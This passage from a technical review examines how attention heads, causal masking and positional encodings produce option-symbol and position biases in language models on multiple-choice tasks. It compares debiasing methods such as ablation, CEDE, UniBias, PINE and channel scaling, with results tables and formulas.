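These scores show which heads carry information about the symbols, but those heads don't necessarily cause errors. Heads that output the right letter would get large scores even in a model that answers equally well with every set of symbols, because changing the symbols changes what they copy. Heads that mainly read the option text, which is the same in both prompts, would tend to get small scores even if they strongly affect the choice.

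Patching heads directly into the output also misses heads, such as the content gatherers in Chinchilla, that work through later heads. The study's formula is also ambiguous, because "logit" could mean the right symbol's score alone or its lead over the wrong symbols. If it means the score alone, a head that raises all four symbols equally could get a large value without affecting any answer.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) shows that a head's score can easily reflect a difference between prompts. The study concerns social bias, such as a model's willingness to say which of two social groups is more trustworthy. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a ranking of heads by their supposed bias looked almost like a ranking by response length, with a correlation of −0.95. When Alam held the prompt constant and asked for short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score.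 Across four types of prompt, prompt type alone explained 64%. Switching off the selected heads did not reduce the bias. Symbol-focused heads also need to be tested by removing them, as Yang and colleagues did.

### What the heads attend to

Yang and colleagues found that the two heads with the largest effects in LLaMA2-7B were head 31 in layer 18 (18.31) and head 29 in layer 24 (24.29). At the last token of the prompt, both attended mainly to the four option symbols, and 18.31 gave the most weight to the symbol the model then chose. In contrast, 12.26 and 29.15, the two heads with the smallest effects among the top 32, spread their attention over the question and the text of the options.

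Yang and colleagues conclude that the key heads make the model rely too heavily on symbols. They trace this to training on next-token prediction, which rewards a model for finding the symbol that should come next. But the same training produced the heads that attend to text, so it can't by itself explain why some heads attend only to symbols. The method also partly produces the link between large effects and attention to symbols, since only the symbols differed between the prompts.

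A head that attends to option symbols may still depend on option content. Head 18.31 may be looking up the symbol of an option that earlier heads have selected, as the correct letter heads in Chinchilla seem to do. Head 18.31's extra attention to the chosen symbol fits this explanation, because a head that followed symbols alone would not be expected to change its target from question to question.

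Yang and colleagues also exclude attention to the start-of-text token and to line breaks, which they regard as having special effects in language models. But Tulchinskii and colleagues had read good answers from heads that attend to the line breaks after options. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* examines labels and line breaks separately, and warns that the vectors at the labels can show clear structure simply because the four labels are different tokens. Some of the attention that Yang and colleagues excluded may therefore be attention to content.

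### Removing the heads

Removing the heads is a better test of their role. Yang and colleagues either zeroed the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects in LLaMA2-7B or replaced those outputs with averages over 1,000 questions that used all four symbol sets. The table shows the results on MMLU for these two methods and for CEDE, the researchers' own method. The gap is the difference between the best and worst symbol sets.

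| | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 36.52% | 25.51% | 37.62% | 39.06% | 34.68% | 13.6 points |
| Zero ablation | 34.51% | 32.54% | 38.79% | 35.97% | 35.45% | 6.3 points |
| Mean ablation | 33.54% | 27.87% | 37.21% | 37.57% | 34.05% | 9.7 points |
| CEDE | 38.11% | 35.85% | 38.14% | 39.53% | 37.91% | 3.7 points |

Zero ablation of these heads cut the accuracy gap between symbol sets by more than half, partly by lowering the best scores. Accuracy fell by 2 points with A–D and by 3 with x1–x4. Among the three sets other than Roman numerals, the gap grew from 2.5 to 4.3 points. Removing the heads helped mainly with Roman numerals, which the model had handled very badly.

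With Roman numerals, the unchanged model scored 25.5%, about what it would get by guessing, and zero ablation raised this by 7 points. Switching off heads adds no knowledge, so the rest of the model must have held usable information about the right answers that the 32 heads kept from reaching the output. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the heads pushed the model towards one numeral or disturbed its choice in a less regular way. They also didn't switch off 32 random heads for comparison.

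Mean ablation, which keeps each head's typical output, recovered much less of the lost accuracy with Roman numerals. This suggests that the typical output contributed to the loss, as it would if the heads added a similar unhelpful signal on every question.

The results on RACE were mixed. On RACE-High, zero ablation raised accuracy with all four symbol sets, including from 39.42% to 40.77% with letters. On RACE-Middle, it raised accuracy from 26.04% to 35.79% with Roman numerals but lowered it with the other three sets. Whether these heads help or harm accuracy can evidently depend on the kind of symbol or question.

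### How a head can interfere with a task

Models are trained to predict a huge range of text, so a head that helps with most of it can still do damage on one type of prompt. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find such heads. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), then trains only the gates to make the right answers more probable.

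A gate may end up near 1 because its head is useful or because the head makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues train the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 |
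| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

An interfering head is one whose gate closes even when training favours open gates. The researchers tested this by switching heads on and off in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the most interfering heads made the right answers more probable, and removing facilitating heads made them less probable.

Whether a head interferes depends heavily on the other heads. Nam and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starts. On CommonsenseQA, between 22% and 56% of heads interfered in at least one run, depending on the model, but at most 0.6% did so in all ten. Across all the tasks, which also included syntax and mathematics, no model had more than 1.3% of heads that always interfered.

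Two hypothetical heads show how a head's role can change. One always adds 2 to the score of A, and the other always adds 2 to the score of B. The rest of the model scores the right letter 1 point higher than the wrong one. The table shows the right letter's total score minus the wrong letter's, so a negative number means a wrong answer.

| Heads switched on | Right answer is A | Right answer is B |
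|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | +1 |
| Only the head that favours A | +3 | −1 |
| Only the head that favours B | −1 | +3 |
| Neither | +1 | +1 |

Removing the head that favours A causes errors when the other head is on, so it counts as facilitating, but corrects errors when the other head is already off, so it counts as interfering. Measuring heads one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did to choose their 32, therefore can't predict the effect of removing all 32 together.

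*Causal Head Gating* did not test option bias, but researchers could use its method to do so. Training the gates on questions labelled with Roman numerals would show directly which heads interfere with that symbol set. Researchers could then apply the same gates to questions labelled with letters to see whether those heads help there.

### Keeping a head's answer and reducing its bias

Zero ablation throws away whatever a head contributes to the right answer together with its bias. Yang and colleagues designed CEDE, short for "causal effect driven debiasing", to keep the useful part. They assume that the output *v* of each head is a sum of two vectors:

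$$v = v_{\text{bias}} + v_{\text{answer}}$$

They also assume that the answer parts average to zero over many questions with different symbols. If so, the head's average output contains only bias, and subtracting this average from the output on a particular question gives the direction of the answer. CEDE then moves the output further in that direction:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\, \hat{e}\,(v - v_{\text{avg}})$$

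Here *ê* is a weight based on the head's causal effect, and α = 20 sets the overall strength. The same formula can be written as

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{avg}} + (1 + \alpha\, \hat{e})(v - v_{\text{avg}})$$

CEDE leaves the average unchanged and amplifies every departure from it, so it doesn't remove the supposed bias. Yang and colleagues describe the weights as lying roughly between 0 and 1, but their formula makes the 32 weights add up to 32, so the average weight is 1. With α = 20, the method multiplies the departure by 21 for a head with a weight of 1.

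A made-up example shows how this differs from ablation. A head pushes towards A over B by 2.0 on average, but on one question whose right answer is B, its answer part pushes towards B by 0.5.

| Treatment | Push towards A over B |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | +2.0 |
| Average subtracted | −0.5 |
| CEDE, weight of 1 | −8.5 |

CEDE makes the head's answer part so large that the constant bias no longer matters. Subtracting the average would be the more obvious way to remove the bias, and would leave the answer part at its original strength. CEDE would amplify an answer part that favoured the wrong option just as much, so its success on MMLU suggests that the selected heads usually favour the right one. This is further reason to think that they are not simply biased.

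The assumption about averages is also doubtful. The answer parts can cancel if the options are right equally often and the head represents them symmetrically, but an uneven sample would leave some of the answer in the average. Averaging over different symbol sets is also a problem, because a head may have one typical output for letters and another for Roman numerals. The overall average then lies between them, and CEDE amplifies the difference between that average and the typical output for Roman numerals as if it were part of the answer.

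CEDE raised accuracy on MMLU with every symbol set, and the largest gain was with Roman numerals, from 25.5% to 35.9%. With a solved example in the prompt, it raised accuracy with Roman numerals from 27.6% to 35.7% and left accuracy with numbers almost unchanged. It equalised the sets less well on RACE-Middle, where it reduced the gap from 23.5 to 11.9 points. Zero ablation reduced that gap slightly further, to 10.9 points, but gave lower accuracy than CEDE.

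Most of CEDE's gain doesn't depend on the causal effects it is named after. Without the weights based on those effects, accuracy on MMLU with Roman numerals still reached 33.3%. Yang and colleagues also varied α for Roman numerals on RACE-Middle, where CEDE helped most. An α of 3 already gave a clear improvement, but at 100, accuracy fell and the model produced noisy text instead of the listed symbols.

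The detailed debiasing experiments cover only LLaMA2-7B. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) offers some support for the general idea of changing heads selectively. In a pilot study of gender bias in four models, removing a small part of the selected heads' outputs preserved the models' ability to predict ordinary text better than zeroing the whole heads did. However, Jahan removed the suspect part, while CEDE amplifies the rest.

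### UniBias: finding components that hardly respond to the question

Patching can miss a constant push towards a letter or place. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, search for components that supply such a push, among both attention heads and feed-forward value vectors. They use the logit lens to turn each component's output at the last token into scores for the possible answers, such as A to D. They call a component biased if it meets three conditions:

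- its scores for the answer labels are high overall, so it has something to do with the answer;
- it favours some labels over others;
- its contribution varies little between questions.

The last condition separates a bias from a useful response to content. For value vectors, Zhou and colleagues measure the variation by dividing the standard deviation of the coefficient by its mean. Coefficients of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 on four questions give about 0.04, which suggests that the vector contributes about equally on every question. Coefficients of 0.2, 3.9, 0.1 and 3.8 have the same mean but give about 0.93, because the vector is strongly active on only two of the questions.

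The published formula for the second condition appears to contain a misprint. It adds up the differences between each label's score and the average score, and that sum is always zero. The method presumably ignores the sign of each difference.

Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations on a small sample, with 20 questions for each correct label. They keep the combination that makes the model's average scores for the labels most even, then switch off the components that those thresholds select.

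In Llama-2 7B, researchers found a source for each of the two biases that favour "A" in an ordinary list. The feed-forward value vectors together favoured the letter A, while one attention head attended mostly to the first option, whichever answer was right. The feed-forward result comes from adding up the vectors' scores without their coefficients, so a vector that the questions never activate could count as much as one they activate strongly. The head still attended mostly to the first option when the researchers reordered the options. If the label A stayed at the top, though, the head may be attending to the label rather than the position.

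The next table shows how much removing each kind of component changed Llama-2 7B's accuracy. The prompts contained one solved example for each possible answer.

| Components removed | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90% | 41.73% |
| Feed-forward vectors | 51.92% | 42.62% |
| Attention heads | 53.00% | 44.67% |
| Both | 53.10% | 44.83% |

Attention heads account for nearly all of the gain, whereas Li and Gao concluded that feed-forward layers matter more. The solved examples in the prompt may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also found a head that attends mostly to the last example, and removing such heads can improve accuracy without affecting any preference among the options. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of MMLU results across different choices of examples fell from 2.25 to 0.24 points. Llama-2 13B gained less than half a point on either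 benchmark.

Some heads met the conditions on many tasks, including sentiment classification. Zhou and colleagues removed the same eight of these heads from Llama-2 7B for every task, and accuracy on MMLU rose to 44.20%. One of the eight is head 31 in layer 18. If Yang and colleagues count from zero, as Zhou and colleagues do, this is also the head that had the largest effect in Yang and colleagues' study. In that case, UniBias switches off the same head whose response to the question CEDE amplifies, yet the reported accuracy improved with both methods.

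These results are compatible if the head combines a large constant push with a smaller signal about the right answer, like the invented head above. Switching the head off would remove the push and let other heads determine the answer, while CEDE would strengthen the signal enough to outweigh the push. But both methods also changed other heads, so neither result shows what this head does by itself.

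UniBias also works with unlabelled questions if the sample is about twice as large, so researchers could apply it to questions that have no correct answer. But it evens out the labels' average scores, which is only appropriate if the model should choose each label about equally often. In a survey that always puts "agree" at A, a model that really tends to agree would look biased towards A, and UniBias could remove that tendency along with the bias. Shuffling the answers among the labels before selecting the components would reduce that risk.

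## How causal masking and positional encoding favour early or late options

An attention head needs information about order to attend to the first option because of its position rather than its letter, as one head in Llama-2 7B may do. A transformer gets this information only from the causal mask and the positional encoding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that all other operations, including the feed-forward layers, process a token the same way at every position. A preference for a position must therefore start in attention, although feed-forward layers can pass it on or strengthen it.

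### The mask and the encodings

The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* comes from comparing a query vector *q* with a key vector *k*, both of length *d*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

The causal mask sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. The model can therefore compare option B with option A while processing B, but it can't compare A with B while processing A, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors question. If the two texts swap places, the text that was in A can be compared with the other as it is processed. The last token of the prompt can attend to both options, so the model can still compare them there, but only B's representations can already include information about the other option.

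The mask alone makes order matter. Positional encodings add explicit information about it. An absolute encoding adds a vector for the token's place in the prompt to the token's own vector, so the 40th token always receives the same addition. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which Llama and many other recent models use, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's place. For one pair of dimensions, the comparison becomes

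$$q_i \cdot k_j = |q_i|\,|k_j| \cos\big(\varphi - (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

where φ is the angle between the two vectors before rotation and θ is the rotation per token. Only the distance *i* − *j* matters. If φ is zero and θ is 0.01 radians, the cosine falls from 0.995 at a distance of 10 tokens to 0.54 at 100. RoPE uses many values of θ, and at the slow end, around 0.0001, the cosine at 100 tokens is still 0.99995. Such a pair of dimensions hardly distinguishes the first option from the last. RoPE also doesn't always favour nearby tokens, because when φ isn't zero, the rotation can bring a query and a distant key closer together.

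A decay mask explicitly favours nearby tokens. It subtracts *m*(*i* − *j*) from the score, so each token of distance multiplies the weight by e^(−m) before the weights are scaled to add up to one. The last option is closest to the token that produces the answer, so this decay gives it an advantage over the first.

### Why early tokens gain influence with depth

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out what the causal mask does over many layers. They treat the tokens as points in a graph, with an arrow from *j* to *i* if token *i* may attend to token *j*. Information moves along one arrow per layer, so a token can affect a later one directly or through any chain of tokens between them. Under the causal mask, only the first token has chains leading to every other token.

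Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it may attend to, itself included. Token 1 has only itself, token 2 gives half to each of the first two, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three. After one layer, token 3's vector is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, it again takes a third from each, but token 2's vector now consists half of token 1, and token 3's own vector already contains a third of token 1. Token 1's share of the new mixture is

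$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.61$$

Token 2 has a share of 0.28 and token 3 has 0.11. After a third layer, the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Token 1's share grows even though no token gives it extra attention weight, only because the other tokens' representations also contain information from it.

Wu and colleagues prove that this happens with unequal attention too. They multiply the attention matrices of all the layers to get *P*, whose entry *ij* is the share of token *j* in the final vector of token *i*. With layers numbered from 0 to *t*, they show that for every token after the first,

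$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^{t}$$

so all shares except the first token's shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the query and key weights stay within a fixed size, and that the product of the value matrices does too. Together with softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, this keeps every permitted attention weight above some ε. Each token then gives at least (*j* − 1)ε of its attention to tokens before *j*. Those tokens contain nothing of *j*, because the mask kept them from attending to it, so *j*'s share shrinks by at least that proportion in every layer.

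The theorem describes a network of unlimited depth, and its bound can be very weak at practical depths. With ε = 0.001, the bound only limits the second token's share to 97% after 32 layers. How quickly the first token comes to dominate depends on how evenly the tokens spread their attention.

In most prompts, the first token is a start-of-text marker or part of the instructions, not part of the first option. In a 300-token prompt that ends with four options of 25 tokens each, two layers of equal attention would draw about 94% of the last token's mixture from the text before the options, 2.9% from the first option and 0.4% from the last. The first option has eight times the influence of the last, but both have far less than the text before them. Models also often give the first token a great deal of attention regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink, which Wu and colleagues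 attribute to the same structure. When the first token is a start marker, this does little to favour option A.

A larger share of influence also doesn't imply a preference. The extra information about option A that reaches the last token could equally be that A is wrong. Another mechanism has to turn influence into a choice, such as an attention head that copies the label of the most prominent option.

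### What residual connections, learned attention and distance decay change

The proof covers a much simpler network than a real transformer. That network has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each layer replaces a token's vector with the attention output, whereas a real transformer adds that output to the residual stream. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains that this addition slows the mixing because it keeps reinforcing each token's own representation. Mixing is also slower when attention is concentrated on a few tokens than when it is spread evenly.

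The table repeats the three-token calculation with one change at a time. Each cell gives the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 in token 3's vector. In the second row, each token's new vector is half its old vector and half the output of attention. In the third, 80% of token 3's learned attention goes to token 2 and 10% each to tokens 1 and 3, while 90% of token 2's attention goes to itself. In the last row, attention halves with each step of distance.

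| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.79 / 0.18 / 0.04 |
| Half of each vector kept | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.30 |
| Learned attention to token 2 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.80 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.73 / 0.00 |
| Attention halves with distance | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.57 | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.33 / 0.19 |

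Keeping half of each vector reduces token 1's lead over token 2 from more than 4:1 to less than 2:1. Learned attention can preserve token 2's influence for some time, although token 1's share would still reach 88% after 20 such layers. The proof doesn't guarantee that the first token ever dominates in a trained model, which has many heads and feed-forward layers that keep adding new information to the residual stream.

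With distance decay, the most influential token changes with depth. Token 3 leads after one layer, token 2 narrowly after two, and token 1 after three. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for this contest. Up to constant factors, the influence of a token *x* places back is

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the chains that lead from that token to the current one, and it grows with distance. The second is the cost of decay, which is the same for every chain because the steps always add up to *x*. The product is largest at

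$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

More layers move this peak towards the start of the prompt, and stronger decay moves it towards the end. For 32 layers and *m* = 0.8, the peak lies about 25 tokens back, which might be one option away. At *m* = 0.1 it lies about 295 tokens back, so the earliest token has the most influence in any shorter prompt. The constant factors can differ between tokens, so these distances are only rough.

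Wu and colleagues obtain a similar formula for RoPE by considering only its slowest-rotating dimensions and assuming that queries and keys never end up more than half a turn apart. The decay is much weaker for RoPE because θ, the rotation angle per position, is so small in these dimensions.

In both formulas, influence rises to a single peak and falls on either side of it. Researchers often observe nearly the reverse in language models, where text at the start and end of a prompt has the most influence. This simplified form of the architecture can explain a bias towards early or late text, but not towards both at once.

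Experiments in the same study suggest where the second advantage may come from. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by its label, then a ninth item whose label the network had to find by matching it to one of the eight. In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. The networks still retrieved labels better from early positions, whichever positional encoding they used, and this bias grew with the number of layers. RoPE reduced the bias a little, and a decay mask reduced it much more.

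In a second experiment, the matching item was either first or last in each training example. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the first place but not the last. Those with RoPE or an absolute encoding learned to favour both, and did worst when the match was in the middle. No other training set produced this weakness in the middle, whether the match was always first, always in the middle, always last or placed at random. The mask therefore creates a built-in bias towards early text, while the encodings let a network learn whatever positional pattern its training data contain. It is an open question whether ordinary text favours both ends in this way, and these networks were matching vectors rather than weighing options.

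### Signs of the same forces in trained models

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of causal attention and positional encoding (RoPE) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a question with 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and ran it both normally and with all attention between documents blocked. They compared the two runs at each position of the answer document and found that causal attention generally helped early documents, while RoPE generally helped late ones. The model was not trained with attention blocked this way, so part of the difference between runs may come from the disruption.

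Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They asked Mistral-7B to find the value belonging to a given key in a list of 50 pairs. The model did worst when the pair was in the middle. They then changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 only, so that the right pair's tokens could not attend to anything before it, as if the pair came first. In layers 15 to 20, where the mask and positional encoding were unchanged, the model attended more to the pair wherever it was in the list, and accuracy rose too. Attention to a pair in the middle almost matched the level at the beginning.

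The early layers must have written something into the residual stream that later heads used. Yu and colleagues take it to be information about position. It might also be a cleaner representation of the pair's content, since a pair that can't attend to the 24 pairs before it doesn't take in information from them. Giving the pair the positional encoding of the first place without changing the mask didn't help, and it lowered accuracy for pairs near the end. So in this model, the advantage of early pairs didn't come from the positional encoding.

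### When the options come before the evidence

The mask also limits what an option's tokens can encode when the relevant text comes after them. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading-comprehension benchmarks. Each prompt contained a passage, a question and four options, in one of two orders. The table gives average accuracy, including results for three interventions.

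| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Same order, options unable to attend to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Same order, option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Same order, options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Putting the passage last lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, to about the same level as with no passage at all. Ok and Lee considered two other explanations. If the order were merely unfamiliar, solved examples in that order should help, but five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models could no longer retrieve the options by the end of the passage, they should have failed to repeat them, but they could repeat them as well as before or better.

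They also compared architectures. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5 models, whose encoder has no causal mask, and 0.02 points in encoder-only models such as BERT. This comparison is weaker evidence than the interventions, because these models differ from the others in training as well as masking, and a model that answers at chance would also show no gap.

When the passage comes last, the causal mask stops the options from attending to it, but the passage's tokens can attend to the options. The model could therefore represent at those tokens that a sentence supports option C, although Ok and Lee conclude that it can compare the passage with the options only at the final token. The models evidently make poor use of this route, but they may make some use of it. Accuracy was 12 points higher with the passage last than in the altered passage-first prompt, where neither the options nor the passage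 could attend to each other. However, the altered mask may also have disrupted the models in other ways.

Copying the option vectors recovered 6 of the lost points, and repeating the options recovered 8. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the gap between the orders, to 7.5 points. But accuracy in both orders was lower than with direct scoring, and Ok and Lee warn that the two scoring methods aren't comparable.

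The loss was 22.4 points when the right answer was A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. Ok and Lee suggest that D suffers least because it is closest to the passage. The mask alone can't explain this difference, since it prevents all four options from attending to the passage. Distance decay might explain it, and so might a tendency to answer "D" when the evidence is hard to use, which would reduce the loss when D is right. Because D was always last, the figures are consistent with a preference for either the letter or the position.

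Repetition could also reduce the inequality within a list of options, because every option in the second copy comes after the whole first copy. Ok and Lee repeated the options to place them after the passage, but didn't measure whether this also made the model choose more evenly between letters.

### Making the order of options invisible

Wang and colleagues designed PINE, a method that removes information about the order of chosen segments of the prompt, such as two answers the model has to judge. It works on a trained model without further training and makes two changes in every layer and head.

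The method changes the mask so that tokens in one segment can attend to all other segments, including later ones, while attention within each segment stays causal. It also changes the positions that the encoding uses. For each segment, it computes how strongly that segment attends to the others before any positional encoding, averages over tokens so that long segments have no advantage, and places the most relevant segments closest. The attending segment always comes last, because the model has only learned to attend to earlier tokens. With three options, the order might be C, A, B when B is attending and B, C, A when A is attending.

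None of these steps uses the order of the segments in the prompt. The initial token vectors don't depend on that order, and if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on it, neither do the vectors leaving it. The final output therefore doesn't depend on it either. Wang and colleagues prove this for any type of positional encoding, and their proof requires both changes.

They tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The next table gives accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions. The third column is the average of the first two, which is roughly the accuracy expected if the responses were in random order.

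| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Reported for random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
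| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with a random order and report accuracy gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. In four of the six models, though, the reported accuracy for a random order is lower than for either fixed order, which is hard to explain if the same questions and prompts were used. Compared with the average of the two fixed orders, PINE raises accuracy by 3 to 7 points in three models, barely changes it in two and lowers it by 7 points in Qwen-1.5-72B. The evidence that PINE removes the order effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. In answering questions from documents, Llama-3-70B scored 1.2 points higher with PINE when given 10 documents and 2.0 points lower when given 20.

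PINE took about twice as long as a normal run when judging two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code. It also needs access to the model's internals and someone to mark which parts of the prompt may change places.

Blocking attention between segments and giving them all the same positions also hides the order, and takes less compute than PINE. But Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% on the reasoning questions this way, compared with 73.4% with PINE. The model can't relate two responses to each other until the last token, so it seems to lose much of its ability to compare them.

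PINE guarantees invariance to the positions of the options, but not to their labels. If each segment includes its label, moving the text of response A under the label B creates a new segment, which the model can treat differently, so a preference for the letter A can remain.

### Scaling one channel of the residual stream

Yu and colleagues intervened on much less of the model. They looked for individual channels (single entries in the residual-stream vector) whose values rise or fall steadily along the prompt. To find them, they averaged the vectors over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens to cancel out the content. They found such channels in most layers, even in models without positional encodings, and further tests suggested that the causal mask was their main source.

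The method multiplies one of these channels by a factor *s*, which is 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, before the model computes queries and keys. It does this only for the last token's attention and only in middle layers, for example layers 10 to 25 of 32, because wider changes made the models unstable. An automatic search, which takes about ten minutes, keeps the ten channels that change most smoothly and picks the one that works best on 100 sample tasks.

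The table shows accuracy at retrieving a value from 140 pairs, before and after scaling, for three places of the right pair.

| Model | Start | Middle | End | Average over five places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 98.6% → 97.6% | 62.4% → 97.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 82.3% → 97.5% |
| MPT-30B | 71.4% → 99.0% | 31.6% → 48.6% | 74.0% → 69.4% | 50.7% → 65.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.6% → 97.2% | 64.2% → 80.8% | 18.2% → 35.4% | 62.2% → 73.1% |
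| LLaMA-2-13B | 74.2% → 41.2% | 70.4% → 49.6% | 86.8% → 84.8% | 71.0% → 53.9% |

Gemma's weakness in the middle disappeared almost completely, while LLaMA-2-13B lost 17 points on average. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.6% at the start and rose from 78.0% to 94.6% at the end, so the method partly traded accuracy at the start for accuracy at the end. When Yu and colleagues varied the factor in Vicuna-7B, factors above 1 moved attention towards the start of the list and negative factors moved it towards the end. This graded response is good evidence that the channel affects where the last token attends.

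These lists were about 10,000 tokens long, and a channel whose value changes slowly over thousands of tokens may have nearly the same value at options A and D. Yu and colleagues tested three of the scaled models on MMLU to check whether the scaling had harmed their performance. Accuracy barely changed, for example from 60.31% to 60.38% in Mistral-7B. They didn't reorder the options, so it isn't known whether the scaling reduces a preference for options in certain positions.

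### Order effects without a causal mask

A model can depend on the order of options even without a causal mask. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a non-autoregressive classifier with 421 million parameters. Its encoder processes the whole prompt at once, with attention in both directions, and two small layers then score each option from a marker in front of it. These layers contain no positional information, so order can affect the scores only through the encoder's rotary positional encoding.

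The researchers tested Laya on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options, presenting the options in several orders, and the answer changed for 25.8% of the questions. Accuracy was 77.1% with the right option first and 67.0% with it last. They then trained Laya further on 2,818 examples in three ways: with options in a fixed order, with options shuffled, and with shuffling plus a "parallel layout". In that layout, all options start at the same position in the positional encoding and can't attend to one another inside the encoder.

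They also tested each version on options with identical descriptions, with each option name appearing equally often in every position. The last column shows the probability of the most favoured of the 12 positions divided by that of the least favoured.

| Version | Answers that changed with order | Most to least favoured place |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 4.9 |
| Further training, fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 |
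| Further training, shuffled options | 7.2% | 2.2 |
| Further training, parallel layout | 0.5% | 1.2 |

More than half of the improvement came from further training alone. Shuffling removed another 4.2 points. However, repeating the training from other random starts gave 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and 8.6% to 13.8% without it, so the separate effect of shuffling is less certain than the first runs suggest.

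When the options were identical, the model trained on shuffled options preferred particular positions more strongly than the one trained in a fixed order. Khan and L conclude that shuffled training removes most changes of answer on realistic questions but leaves a latent position preference that only the new layout removes. The new layout gave the most even results with 3, 5 and 12 options, though the model trained in a fixed order was nearly as even with 12.

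Testing a remedy only on questions with clear answers can miss a bias that identical options reveal. On the 12-option questions, the shuffled model's accuracy no longer depended measurably on the position of the right answer, even with 24 orders per question. Yet the same model favoured some positions by 2.2 to 1 when the options were identical. Questions about opinions or preferences may often be closer to this second case, where the content gives the model nothing to go on. However, Laya's questions all had right answers, which a language model had written and checked. A second language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels.

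The parallel layout barely reduced accuracy, to 86.0% from 86.3% with shuffling alone, whereas blocking attention between responses had badly hurt Llama-3-8B's performance. Laya could adapt to the new layout during training, and its last two layers still let the options exchange information.

The layout reduced the preference for option names only slightly. With 12 identical options, giving every name an equal share would have meant moving 6.2% of the probability, compared with 6.7% after shuffled training alone.

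## First, last and middle options: serial-position patterns inside the model

People recalling a list of words do best with the first few (primacy) and the last few (recency), so their accuracy forms a U when plotted against position in the list. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported a similar curve for language models answering questions from several documents. The models did worst when the relevant document was in the middle.

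Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to the human one on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The prompt listed up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", continued with some unrelated text, and ended with an unfinished sentence about what Paul has. Recall by position was again U-shaped. As the list grew, accuracy hardly changed for the first two or three facts and the last one or two.

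### Recalling an item and choosing one

In a recall test, the question identifies one item, and position affects whether the model finds it. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to compare all the options and choose one. A recall curve doesn't show which options a model favours, because that also depends on which ones it picks when it is wrong.

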